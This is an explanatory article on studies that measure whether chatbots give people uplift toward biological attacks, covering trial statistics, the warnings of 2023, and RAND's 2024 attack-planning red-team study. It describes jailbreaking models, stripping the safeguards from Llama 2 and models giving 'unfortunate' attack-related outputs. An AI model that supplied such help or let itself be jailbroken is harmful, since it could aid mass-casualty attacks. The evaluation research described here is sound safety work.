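# AI misuse uplift studies that found less than experts feared

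## What an uplift study measures and what a null result means

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Some of these studies concern ordinary work such as programming or customer service. Others concern harm, particularly whether a chatbot would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. From 2023, many specialists in biosecurity and AI warned that it would. Several controlled trials then found little or no measurable help. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported such results in 2024 for tasks done on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a similar result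 for beginners in a laboratory. How reassuring these findings are depends on what the researchers compared and how small an effect they could detect.

### The comparison

Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which may use the AI model, or a control group, which may not, so the groups should differ on average only in their access to the model. In the Active Site trial, 77 people could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Another 76 could use only the internet, with chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines blocked.

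Without a control group, a tester can show that a chatbot gives out a dangerous fact but not that this increases the risk, since the same fact may be in a textbook. The important measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that in red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model but rarely compare it with what a motivated person could do using a web search.

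A control group without AI help is getting harder to arrange. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that researchers may limit the control group to the online resources of 2023, because search engines now include AI and some of what people read online is AI-generated. If the control group gets AI help, measured uplift shrinks regardless of what the model can do.

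The word "uplift" also implies that AI access improves performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. They apply it to any task, while the UK government's AI Safety Institute reserves "human uplift evaluations" for harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt.

### One result, three numbers

Suppose 200 beginners attempt a laboratory task. Of the 100 without AI, 20 succeed, and of the 100 with AI, 30 do. A researcher can report this as a gain of 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so here it is 30% over 20%, or 1.5. ("Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the success rate.) Odds compare successes with failures, so they are 30 to 70 with AI and 20 to 80 without. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio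 of about 1.7.

These numbers can drift far apart. All three invented trials below have the same risk ratio.

| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1 point | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 10 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 30 points | 1.5 | 6.0 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of success in two groups, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that six times as many people succeeded. Similarly, "50% more successes" may mean that only one more person succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the plain ratio of the two groups' results because it can be compared across tasks scored in different units. If nobody in the control group succeeds, that ratio becomes infinite, and they would treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. The warning needs care in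 a small trial, where one lucky success in the group using the model would be enough to trigger it if nobody in the control group succeeded.

### What the participants do, and who they are

Answers to questions are the easiest thing to measure, because each person can answer many of them and data accumulate quickly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology test questions with or without AI ("in silico" means on a computer). But someone who correctly answers a question about a procedure may still be unable to make the procedure work.

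In other studies, such as RAND's 2024 study of attack planning, participants write a plan that specialists then grade. A plan covers more of the path to an attack than a quiz does, but nobody tries it out, and a fluent plan may still fail in the lab. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies of chemical and biological risk, and many of them doubted that paper exercises represent a real threat well.

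The most demanding studies take place in a wet lab, where people handle cells, DNA and liquids. Researchers can observe tacit knowledge only in this setting. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing, such as keeping a sample sterile or seeing that cells are unwell. Wet-lab studies take a lot of time and money. Active Site's participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. For ethical and safety reasons, researchers must also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one. Hong and colleagues used a non-pathogenic virus, and they left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Because written questions don't test tacit knowledge, a model might show large uplift on them and little in the lab without the two findings contradicting each other.

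"Novice" has no fixed meaning. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, and about half of those they recruited came from biological fields of study. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, which should help them get more out of a model, but they also need less help. Because of these differences, a result for novices does not carry over to experts, or the reverse.

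A trial's result also depends on which version of the model it tests. Commercial chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, and their developers may add classifiers, which are separate filters for such requests. A trial with these safeguards on measures the uplift from the product as sold, while a trial with a research version that does not refuse measures the uplift the underlying model could provide if the safeguards failed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several studies and reports that a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included both versions. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants in Active Site's trial used models with the classifiers off, so the classifiers cannot account for its result.

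Even when a model's safeguards are removed, beginners may be poor at elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model is capable of. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using chatbots, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Their trial measured what these participants got from the models, which may be less than more practised users would get.

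All these choices should follow from a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they have, what they are trying to do and where AI would help. A study of undergraduates with a stocked laboratory is directly relevant to some attackers but only loosely relevant to others.

### P-values, intervals and power

In the invented trial, 30 people succeeded with AI and 20 without. Chance could produce this gap even if the model were useless, because more of the able participants might land in the AI group. The p-value is a way to allow for this. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test, usually that of no effect, and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. For 30 against 20, a standard two-sided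 test gives about 0.10. If the model had no effect, roughly one such trial in ten would show a gap at least this wide in either direction.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. The invented trial's p-value is higher, so it has a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. This does not show that the model has no effect, or that there is a 10% chance it has none. The p-value is calculated by assuming no effect, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true.

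A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. For the invented trial, the interval around the risk ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that more than doubles their success. With the same percentages and 1,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 1.8, and the result would be statistically significant. The "95%" means that, over many valid studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading it as a 95% chance that one particular interval contains the true effect.

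Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If a model raises success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people in each group has a power of only about 37%, so it would return a null result about 63% of the time. To raise the power to 90%, researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group. Few studies are that large. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, in biology and other fields, had a median of 110 participants in total. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The paper states that the pilot was too small to yield significant results, and it justifies such work partly by what researchers can learn from direct observation.

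Specialists disagree about whether to guard more against missed effects or false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they ask for at least 95% power with the usual 0.05 threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Each position makes sense for its own purpose, but the stricter threshold reduces power. In the invented trial, power would fall from 37% to about 12%, and a null result would then carry almost no information.

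Power is also low when almost everyone fails, because a difference between the groups cannot show (a floor effect). In the top row of the table, for example, with two successes against three, nobody could tell a real 50% gain from luck. Something similar happened in Active Site's study, where four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have moved the ratio to 0.99. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by scoring intermediate steps as well as final success, as Hong and colleagues did.

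### "No difference found" and "a large difference ruled out"

A study that finds no significant difference needs further evidence to show that the difference is smaller than a given size. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes the standard method, the equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data are incompatible with an effect at least that large. Halsey's example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, where a difference under 10 beats a minute is too small to matter. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which doesn't show whether the difference is that small. Two further tests, one against a rise of 10 beats and one against a fall of 10, give p-values of 0.003 and 0.01, which justify concluding that any difference is too small to matter. For a safety question, only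 the upper limit matters, because the concern is that a model makes attackers more capable.

Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 journal articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Several null results together are not necessarily strong evidence of no effect either. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

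The Active Site trial supports the stronger kind of claim, within limits. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five laboratory tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and they concluded that average effects above about 2.6-fold were unlikely. Greenland and colleagues would add that this bound is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Whether the bound is reassuring also depends on the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example, and the bound is well below that. It would not reassure a reader who worries about a doubling, because the interval includes twofold effects.

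### Four explanations of a gap

When experts expect a large effect and a trial produces a null result, there are four broad explanations for the gap. More than one can apply to the same trial, and the explanations may differ between trials.

- Expert judgement was inflated: specialists expected more practical help from chatbots than people in fact got.
- The trials were too small: the models did help, but with so few participants, or so few successes, the researchers were unlikely to detect it.
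- The trials tested the wrong threat: the participants, tasks, time limits or tools differed from those of the attackers who matter, so that a correct result in the trial says little about them.
- The results held only for the models of their day: the experts were wrong about the models that researchers tested but may be right about later ones.

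## What experts feared before the first trials

Experts' claims in 2023 varied a good deal in strength, but they shared the premise that some would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge that a chatbot could supply. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could put existing capabilities within reach of more people. One of Sandbrink's examples, which the anonymous blogger 1a3orn quotes in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed. Its lead scientist, a virologist with a PhD, may not have grasped the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which ChatGPT could have explained. Sandbrink left open how much better a chatbot would be than a search engine as a teacher, and called the risks "still largely speculative".

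### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI published an early test in March 2023 in its system card on GPT-4's risks, which is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Red teamers researched a set of questions using GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that in some cases it saved several hours without any loss of accuracy. The comparison was informal, and the testers chose the questions themselves. They measured how quickly people found information, which doesn't show that anyone could do something new with it.

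OpenAI called access to GPT-4 "an insufficient condition for proliferation", because an attacker would also need materials and equipment that export controls and licensing make hard to get. The red teamers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and they did not set out to estimate how likely misuse was.

Anthropic's warning was stronger and came with less evidence that outsiders could check. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described six months of work with biosecurity experts on steps in causing biological harm that depend on knowledge missing from Google and textbooks. Amodei said models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them within two to three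 years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

Amodei called this a straightforward extrapolation. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these amount to roughly a sixfold to twentyfold increase every year in the resources that go into a model. But how large an increase would close the gaps in biology was a judgement, and Amodei offered senators the details only in private.

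A post that Anthropic published the same month, which 1a3orn also quotes, concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only internet access, and that this effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Press accounts were blunter. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years", which was his earliest date, but left out his condition about safeguards.

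### A class, a hackathon and RAND's interim report

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As far as 1a3orn could tell, policy documents cited this paper most often. In the class, three groups of three or four non-scientists tried to find out whether chatbots would help an untrained person cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and other chatbots. Students could also use search engines on their own devices.

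After an hour, the student groups reported that the chatbots had named four viruses as possible pandemic threats, directed them to published protocols, and advised them on getting materials and outside help. But the chatbots missed a requirement for producing one of the viruses. Nobody tried a protocol, and the students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through one. Soice and colleagues inferred from the exercise that once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

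The class showed only what students could find out in an hour, not what they could make. It also couldn't show what the chatbots had added, because no group worked with search engines alone. Soice and colleagues described their work as "a qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They made the bold claim that this was due less to the limits of the 2023 models than to the lack of a publicly known and obtainable virus that was especially likely to cause one.

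In October, a team that again included Emily Soice and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested an open-weight model. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot undo the release. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), the team gave 17 people two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the team chose partly because existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

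The version with safeguards refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the version without them nearly always tried to answer. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the information an attacker would need. No participant obtained enough of it in the one to three hours available, although one came very close. The models' false statements wasted a lot of the participants' time. In the team's own tests, the version without safeguards could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which novices are least able to do.

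Gopal and colleagues compared two models, one with its safeguards removed, so their experiment measured what the safeguards held back. It could not measure what either model added to the internet, which participants in both conditions could search. Their main conclusion was that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the means to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards, because removing safeguards is cheap. Removing them from Llama 2 had cost about $200, while training the model had cost several million dollars. The experiment supports the point about safeguards well. The prediction that later models would contain enough knowledge to be dangerous rests on the general trend of progress in AI and doesn't specify when this would happen.

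For its interim report, published on 16 October 2023, RAND had red teams question language models in fictional attack scenarios. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) describes two of these scenarios. In one, the team asked how to obtain and spread the bacterium that causes plague. In the other, the team asked for a cover story for acquiring the bacterium that causes botulism. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the models gave no explicit instructions for making a weapon but did offer guidance that could help in planning an attack. RAND called the outputs concerning but left open whether they went beyond the harmful information already online. It was running a controlled comparison to find out and had no results yet.

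### The sceptics' case

1a3orn's essay proposed that any warning of this kind should be backed by evidence both that chatbots provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that the lack of this information is what stops attackers. If obtaining materials and growing them in quantity made up 99.9% of the difficulty, a chatbot that supplied every missing fact would remove only 0.1% of it.

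1a3orn followed the citations on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Apart from Anthropic's statements, whose data outsiders could not see, the only experiment they led to was the MIT class. Some of those who cited the class had overstated its findings. The Center for AI Safety cited it as showing that chatbots give "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens, but the students had received links to protocols and had not worked through any.

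Readers of the essay objected that nobody in these papers had compared chatbots with a search engine. They were right, and the same was true of the hackathon. It was less true of the field as a whole, since OpenAI's red teamers had made their informal comparison in March. Readers also objected that the policy paper did not call for a ban on current models, quoting a footnote in which its authors "do not claim that existing models are already too risky".

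Gopal and colleagues argued that a chatbot could add to the risk even if the information was already online. It saves people from searching many pages and explains the material in terms they understand, and people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. 1a3orn replied that someone could once have made the same argument against Google, which was easier to search than a library of printed journals. This reply shows that the argument can't justify a ban by itself, but the effect may still be real. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, defends the idea that this convenience matters in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and trying, probably without success, to search for the pieces.

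Other critics emphasised the difficulty of laboratory work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to RAND's interim report that a chatbot might save a little time over a search engine, but asked "do you know how to do the hard lab work" (quoted in DailyAI). Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, made a more detailed case to Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. She argued that each stage of making a weapon needs different, highly trained specialists, and that AI cannot replace their tacit knowledge, which matters especially in biology because the materials are so fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that an attacker could not predict how a new pathogen would behave in a human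 population.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, took part in a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. The title he gave his evidence in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". His position on biology was milder. In *AI doomsday scenarios and how to guard against them*, he accepted that generative AI would save time for someone building a bioweapon, as search engines and word processors already do, but he asked whether it would make an attack much easier, given how many steps one involves. Ng and OpenAI therefore agreed that there was some effect, and a trial would have to measure its size to settle the dispute between Ng and the people he was criticising.

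### Three kinds of claim

The two sides often argued about different claims. In the comments under 1a3orn's essay, one reader objected that nobody serious thought current systems were enough to create significant biological risk. Another replied that an author of the hackathon paper had apparently asserted that week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. Separating these claims shows which ones a trial of 2023 models could test.

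| Claim | Examples from 2023 | Could a trial of 2023 models contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current models already help attackers | Soice and colleagues on access to pandemic agents; OpenAI on hours saved; Anthropic on a small effect | Yes, if it could detect an effect of the size claimed |
| Models will help within some years | Amodei, by 2025 or 2026; Gopal and colleagues, with no date | No |
| Models give alarming answers | The transcripts and reports from the MIT class, the hackathon and RAND | No, but it could show that the answers make little difference |

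Of the claims about current models, the MIT class's was the easiest to refute, because it implied a large effect that even a modest trial might detect. Anthropic's claim of a small effect was much harder to refute, since a trial with a few dozen participants would lack the statistical power to do so. OpenAI's claim was about speed, so a trial that scored only the quality of the finished plans would not test it.

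A null result for 2023 models is indirect evidence about the forecasts. Amodei extrapolated from his observation that models were already filling in some of the difficult steps. If a trial found that this gave people no practical help, his extrapolation would have a weaker starting point, though growth from a low base might still reach a dangerous level by the date he forecast. The proper test was a trial of models from 2025 or 2026 with their safeguards off. Active Site's laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, right at the start of that period. The forecast in the hackathon paper is harder to test because its supporters can always argue that the next model will prove it right.

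Alarming answers are documented, but a trial can change how much people worry about them. RAND's own researchers, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, did this in January 2024 when they reported their final results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They called such answers "unfortunate outputs" and found that the outputs generally matched information readily available on the internet.

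Sandbrink, like Gopal and colleagues, thought that chatbots might encourage more people to try. Such trials can't test this because researchers assign the task to every participant. They can measure how well people do it, but not how many would have attempted it unprompted.

### How widely experts shared the concern

Senators of both parties voiced alarm after Amodei's testimony, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). That November, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". People who knew the biology were concerned too. Rocco Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that Anthropic had hired to spend more than 150 hours testing its Claude model. He told Matsakis that language models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at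 science. Amodei testified that officials and private research institutes briefed on Anthropic's results had all found them "disquieting", but he did not say who they were, and Anthropic had chosen whom to brief.

The clearest statement of expert agreement comes from a 2023 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank that works on nuclear and biological dangers. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), an ITIF critique of early calls for regulation, quotes the report as finding that "experts broadly agree" that the new capabilities would let a wide range of users engineer biology and were therefore "likely to pose some biosecurity risks". Almost anyone could accept that, including Ng. The statement doesn't estimate how much a chatbot would help a novice, and it gives no date.

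Later accounts tend to describe a trend without counting how many experts were worried. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that experts and lawmakers had become "increasingly concerned" over the preceding months, but noted that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI. Mouton and his co-authors at RAND wrote of "concern and speculation", and listed Ng's statement alongside Amodei's testimony and the MIT paper among the contributions to the debate. Matsakis found that AI researchers who worried about bioweapons rarely mentioned the practical obstacles that biosecurity specialists such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described.

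These sources show that prominent people in AI companies, government and biosecurity were worried, and that others with relevant expertise were not convinced. None of the sources reports a survey, so it is an assumption that most experts expected the chatbots of 2023 to give novices substantial help. Numerical forecasts, which would allow a direct comparison with trial results, came later.

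## The 2024 RAND study of attack planning

RAND's interim report of October 2023 left open whether chatbots gave would-be attackers anything they could not already find online. Mouton and colleagues tested this in a controlled comparison, which RAND published in January 2024. Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet, others with the internet alone. Specialists then graded the plans. Those written with a model scored slightly lower on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

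### The teams and their task

The main comparison involved 12 teams, with three working on each of four scenarios. Each scenario specified the attackers and their goals, targets and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group trying to draw attention to its cause, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region to help its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional military campaign. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned one team to use only the internet, one to use the internet and a model they called LLM A, and one to use the internet and LLM B.

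Each team had to produce a detailed written plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, far longer than participants had in the MIT class or the Llama 2 hackathon. The teams could use only English-language sources and could not use the dark web or printed material. Every team received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, with advice on writing prompts and on "jailbreaking", or getting a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse.

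The participants were professional researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, including three extra teams described below. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each of the 12 main teams include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models. Some participants knew little about past biological attacks and why they had failed, which suited a study meant to test whether a model could supply that knowledge. But most of the 2023 warnings featured untrained people rather than researchers, and a model may have less to offer a team that already includes a biologist.

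Gryphon was also the firm Anthropic had hired to test Claude. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies of chatbots and biological risk and found that Gryphon had been involved in three of them. The early studies were therefore less independent of each other than readers might assume from their different publishers.

RAND withheld the names of the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023, because it did not want single examples to mislead people about any one product. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the study as a test of GPT-4, but RAND's report does not confirm this. Walsh (2024) pointed out that without knowing the models, other researchers cannot check whether the same ones give the same result, or relate the result to what a particular model can do.

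### How the adjudicators scored a plan

Eight adjudicators scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, which covers matters such as security and logistics. Two came from RAND and two from Gryphon. The others included a retired senior military officer and two people who worked in biotechnology investment. On their 9-point scale, scores from 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic", and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". A plan with a score of 1 had catastrophic flaws, and one with a 9 had none.

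The adjudicators scored the plans, then met for two days to discuss each one. The adjudicator who had scored a plan lowest explained why, then the one who had scored it highest did the same, and the others added any new points. The adjudicators then submitted final scores. Mouton and colleagues do not mention hiding from the adjudicators which teams had used a model, so expectations about AI could have influenced the scores in either direction.

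The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the two feasibility scores, which is the square root of their product. In scenario 1, for example, the internet-only team scored 3.75 for biology and 2.75 for operations, which gives a viability of 3.21, close to the ordinary average of 3.25. The two averages differ more when one score is much higher than the other. In scenario 3, the team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gives a viability of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The researchers chose the stricter measure because an attack needs both elements, so good logistics cannot make up for biology that would not work.

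### The main result

| Viability score | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the four with only the internet averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points below them (p = 0.25). None of these differences was statistically significant.

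No plan reached "satisfactory", but the 12 scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, so there was room for a useful model to raise a team's score even if the plan was still bad.

On biology alone, the teams with a model averaged 3.38 and the internet-only teams 4.13 (p = 0.37). The highest biology score in the study, 5.75, went to a team with no model. On operations, the teams with a model averaged 3.38 and those without 3.06 (p = 0.41). The biggest advantage for either model was also in operations, where teams with LLM A were 0.88 points ahead (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues thought this could easily be chance, since they compared two models on two measures and only one of the four comparisons favored a model. There was no sign in the chat logs that these teams had got their operational ideas from LLM A.

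With so few teams, one unusual performance could shift the averages. Scenario 4 was the only one in which the teams with a model outscored the internet-only team on average. That internet-only team had used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and its biology score was the lowest of the four internet-only teams, although the adjudicators considered scenario 1 harder. The researchers suspected that the team had underperformed, but they could not rule out that the models had helped in that scenario. In the other three scenarios, the teams with a model averaged a little over half a point lower than the internet-only teams.

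Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study could have detected a difference of about one point, or one step on the scale. This is roughly consistent with the published t-value (the difference divided by its standard error), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about -1.2 to +0.8 points. They also wrote that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Even that sample would probably be too small, because if the scores stayed equally spread out, a difference of that size would need about 16 times as many teams to reach significance on a standard two-sided test.

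### Three extra teams

Three more teams worked on scenario 3, all with a model. Two of them had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The one with LLM A scored 2.12, and RAND reports a score of 1.25 for the one with LLM B. The 1.25 looks like a mistake, because that team's component scores of 3.00 and 1.25 have a geometric mean of 1.94. With either figure, these two teams had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15.

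Of the teams in the study, these inexperienced ones were closest to the people whom the 2023 warnings described. But all of the inexperienced teams had a model, so the study cannot show whether the models helped them. The researchers acknowledged that these teams might have done even worse with only the internet. Even with a 2023 chatbot, the two teams scored below most teams that included a biologist. This is evidence against the boldest claims of that year, though two teams are a small sample.

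The third extra team joined partway through, after the researchers noticed that other teams were struggling to get useful help from the models. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking but had no experience in biology or operations. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams and nearly double the average of the two main teams that used a model in the same scenario.

Mouton and colleagues examined the team's chat logs, talked to its members and concluded that its strong biology score came mainly from diligent reading of academic papers rather than from skill with the model. The team had not relied on the model for its central tactics either. They judged that the academic literature was a more reliable resource than the model for this purpose, and "perhaps, a more concerning" one. If they are right, trouble with refusals was not the main thing holding the other teams back.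 It would also mean that three people without a background in biology could use published research to write a plan that scored well on biology, so the finding offers little reassurance about novices.

This team's score is not directly comparable with the others. Because the team started and finished late, only four adjudicators graded its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. Subtracting 0.50 would give the team 4.74, below the best regular team's 5.11 but above every other team's score.

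Even with that adjustment, the extra teams' scores show how much the results depended on who took part. In scenario 3, the jailbreakers and one of the inexperienced teams scored about three points apart with the same model and the same task. The average difference between teams with and without a model was 0.22. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than access to a model, and Walsh concluded the same. This is plausible, but if it is right, differences between teams could have hidden a moderate effect of the models.

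### What the teams thought of the models

The researchers read the chat logs and debriefed the teams to find out why the models had made so little difference. LLM A's main problem was that it refused to answer many detailed questions, especially about biology, so its users went back to searching the web. One team found it hard to use even as a research assistant and "defaulted to using Google instead". Another said it saved time but offered nothing that was missing from the literature.

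LLM B was more willing to talk about an attack, but its answers came in small pieces and were not always accurate. Teams had to spend time checking them or risk building errors into their plans. One group of users thought the checking might cancel out any benefit. The researchers considered the errors and the lost time plausible reasons for LLM B's lower scores but lacked the evidence to choose between them.

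The teams' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably match their scores. In scenario 1, the team with LLM B said it had gotten the information it needed, but its plan was the worst of the 12. In scenario 4, the team with LLM B thought the model might have slowed it down, but it was the only LLM B team to beat its internet-only counterpart. The highest-scoring of the 12 teams used LLM A and reported more success with the internet. A study that only asked people whether the chatbot helped could have reached quite different conclusions.

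Mouton and colleagues tested both models only with their safeguards on, and they did not test models further trained for the task. The result therefore applies less directly to open-weight models such as Llama 2. The jailbreaking team's experience suggests that removing the refusals might not have helped much in 2023, but that was only one team, and it still had to work around the safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues described four examples of "unfortunate" outputs in the logs, including a comparison of possible biological agents and advice on evading restrictions on drones. In the drone advice, the model appeared to confuse small commercial drones with military aircraft. The researchers called an output "harmful" only if it could substantially increase the risk from an attacker, which they judged by whether it provided useful information that was not otherwise readily accessible. They found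 no outputs that met this standard.

The study aimed partly to learn whether a model makes planning more efficient, and at least one team said that it saved time. But the adjudicators graded only the finished plans, not how long planning took, so the study doesn't test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 saved its testers time.

### How far the conclusion goes

Mouton and colleagues offered three explanations for their null result that did not depend on what the models could do. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. The study's design may have kept them from developing a realistic plan. Or planning a biological attack may be so complex that any plan would have had serious flaws. If either of the first two explanations is right, the study could have produced a null result even with a dangerous model.

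To support the idea that such attacks are intrinsically difficult, the researchers cited the Global Terrorism Database, which records 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. RAND's report gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is 0.017 percent. The biological attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, with a median of zero. The review article *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a similar count of 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. These figures confirm that biological terrorism is rare and has killed few people, but they can't establish whether terrorists lacked the knowledge, materials or laboratory skill, or simply preferred bombs and guns.

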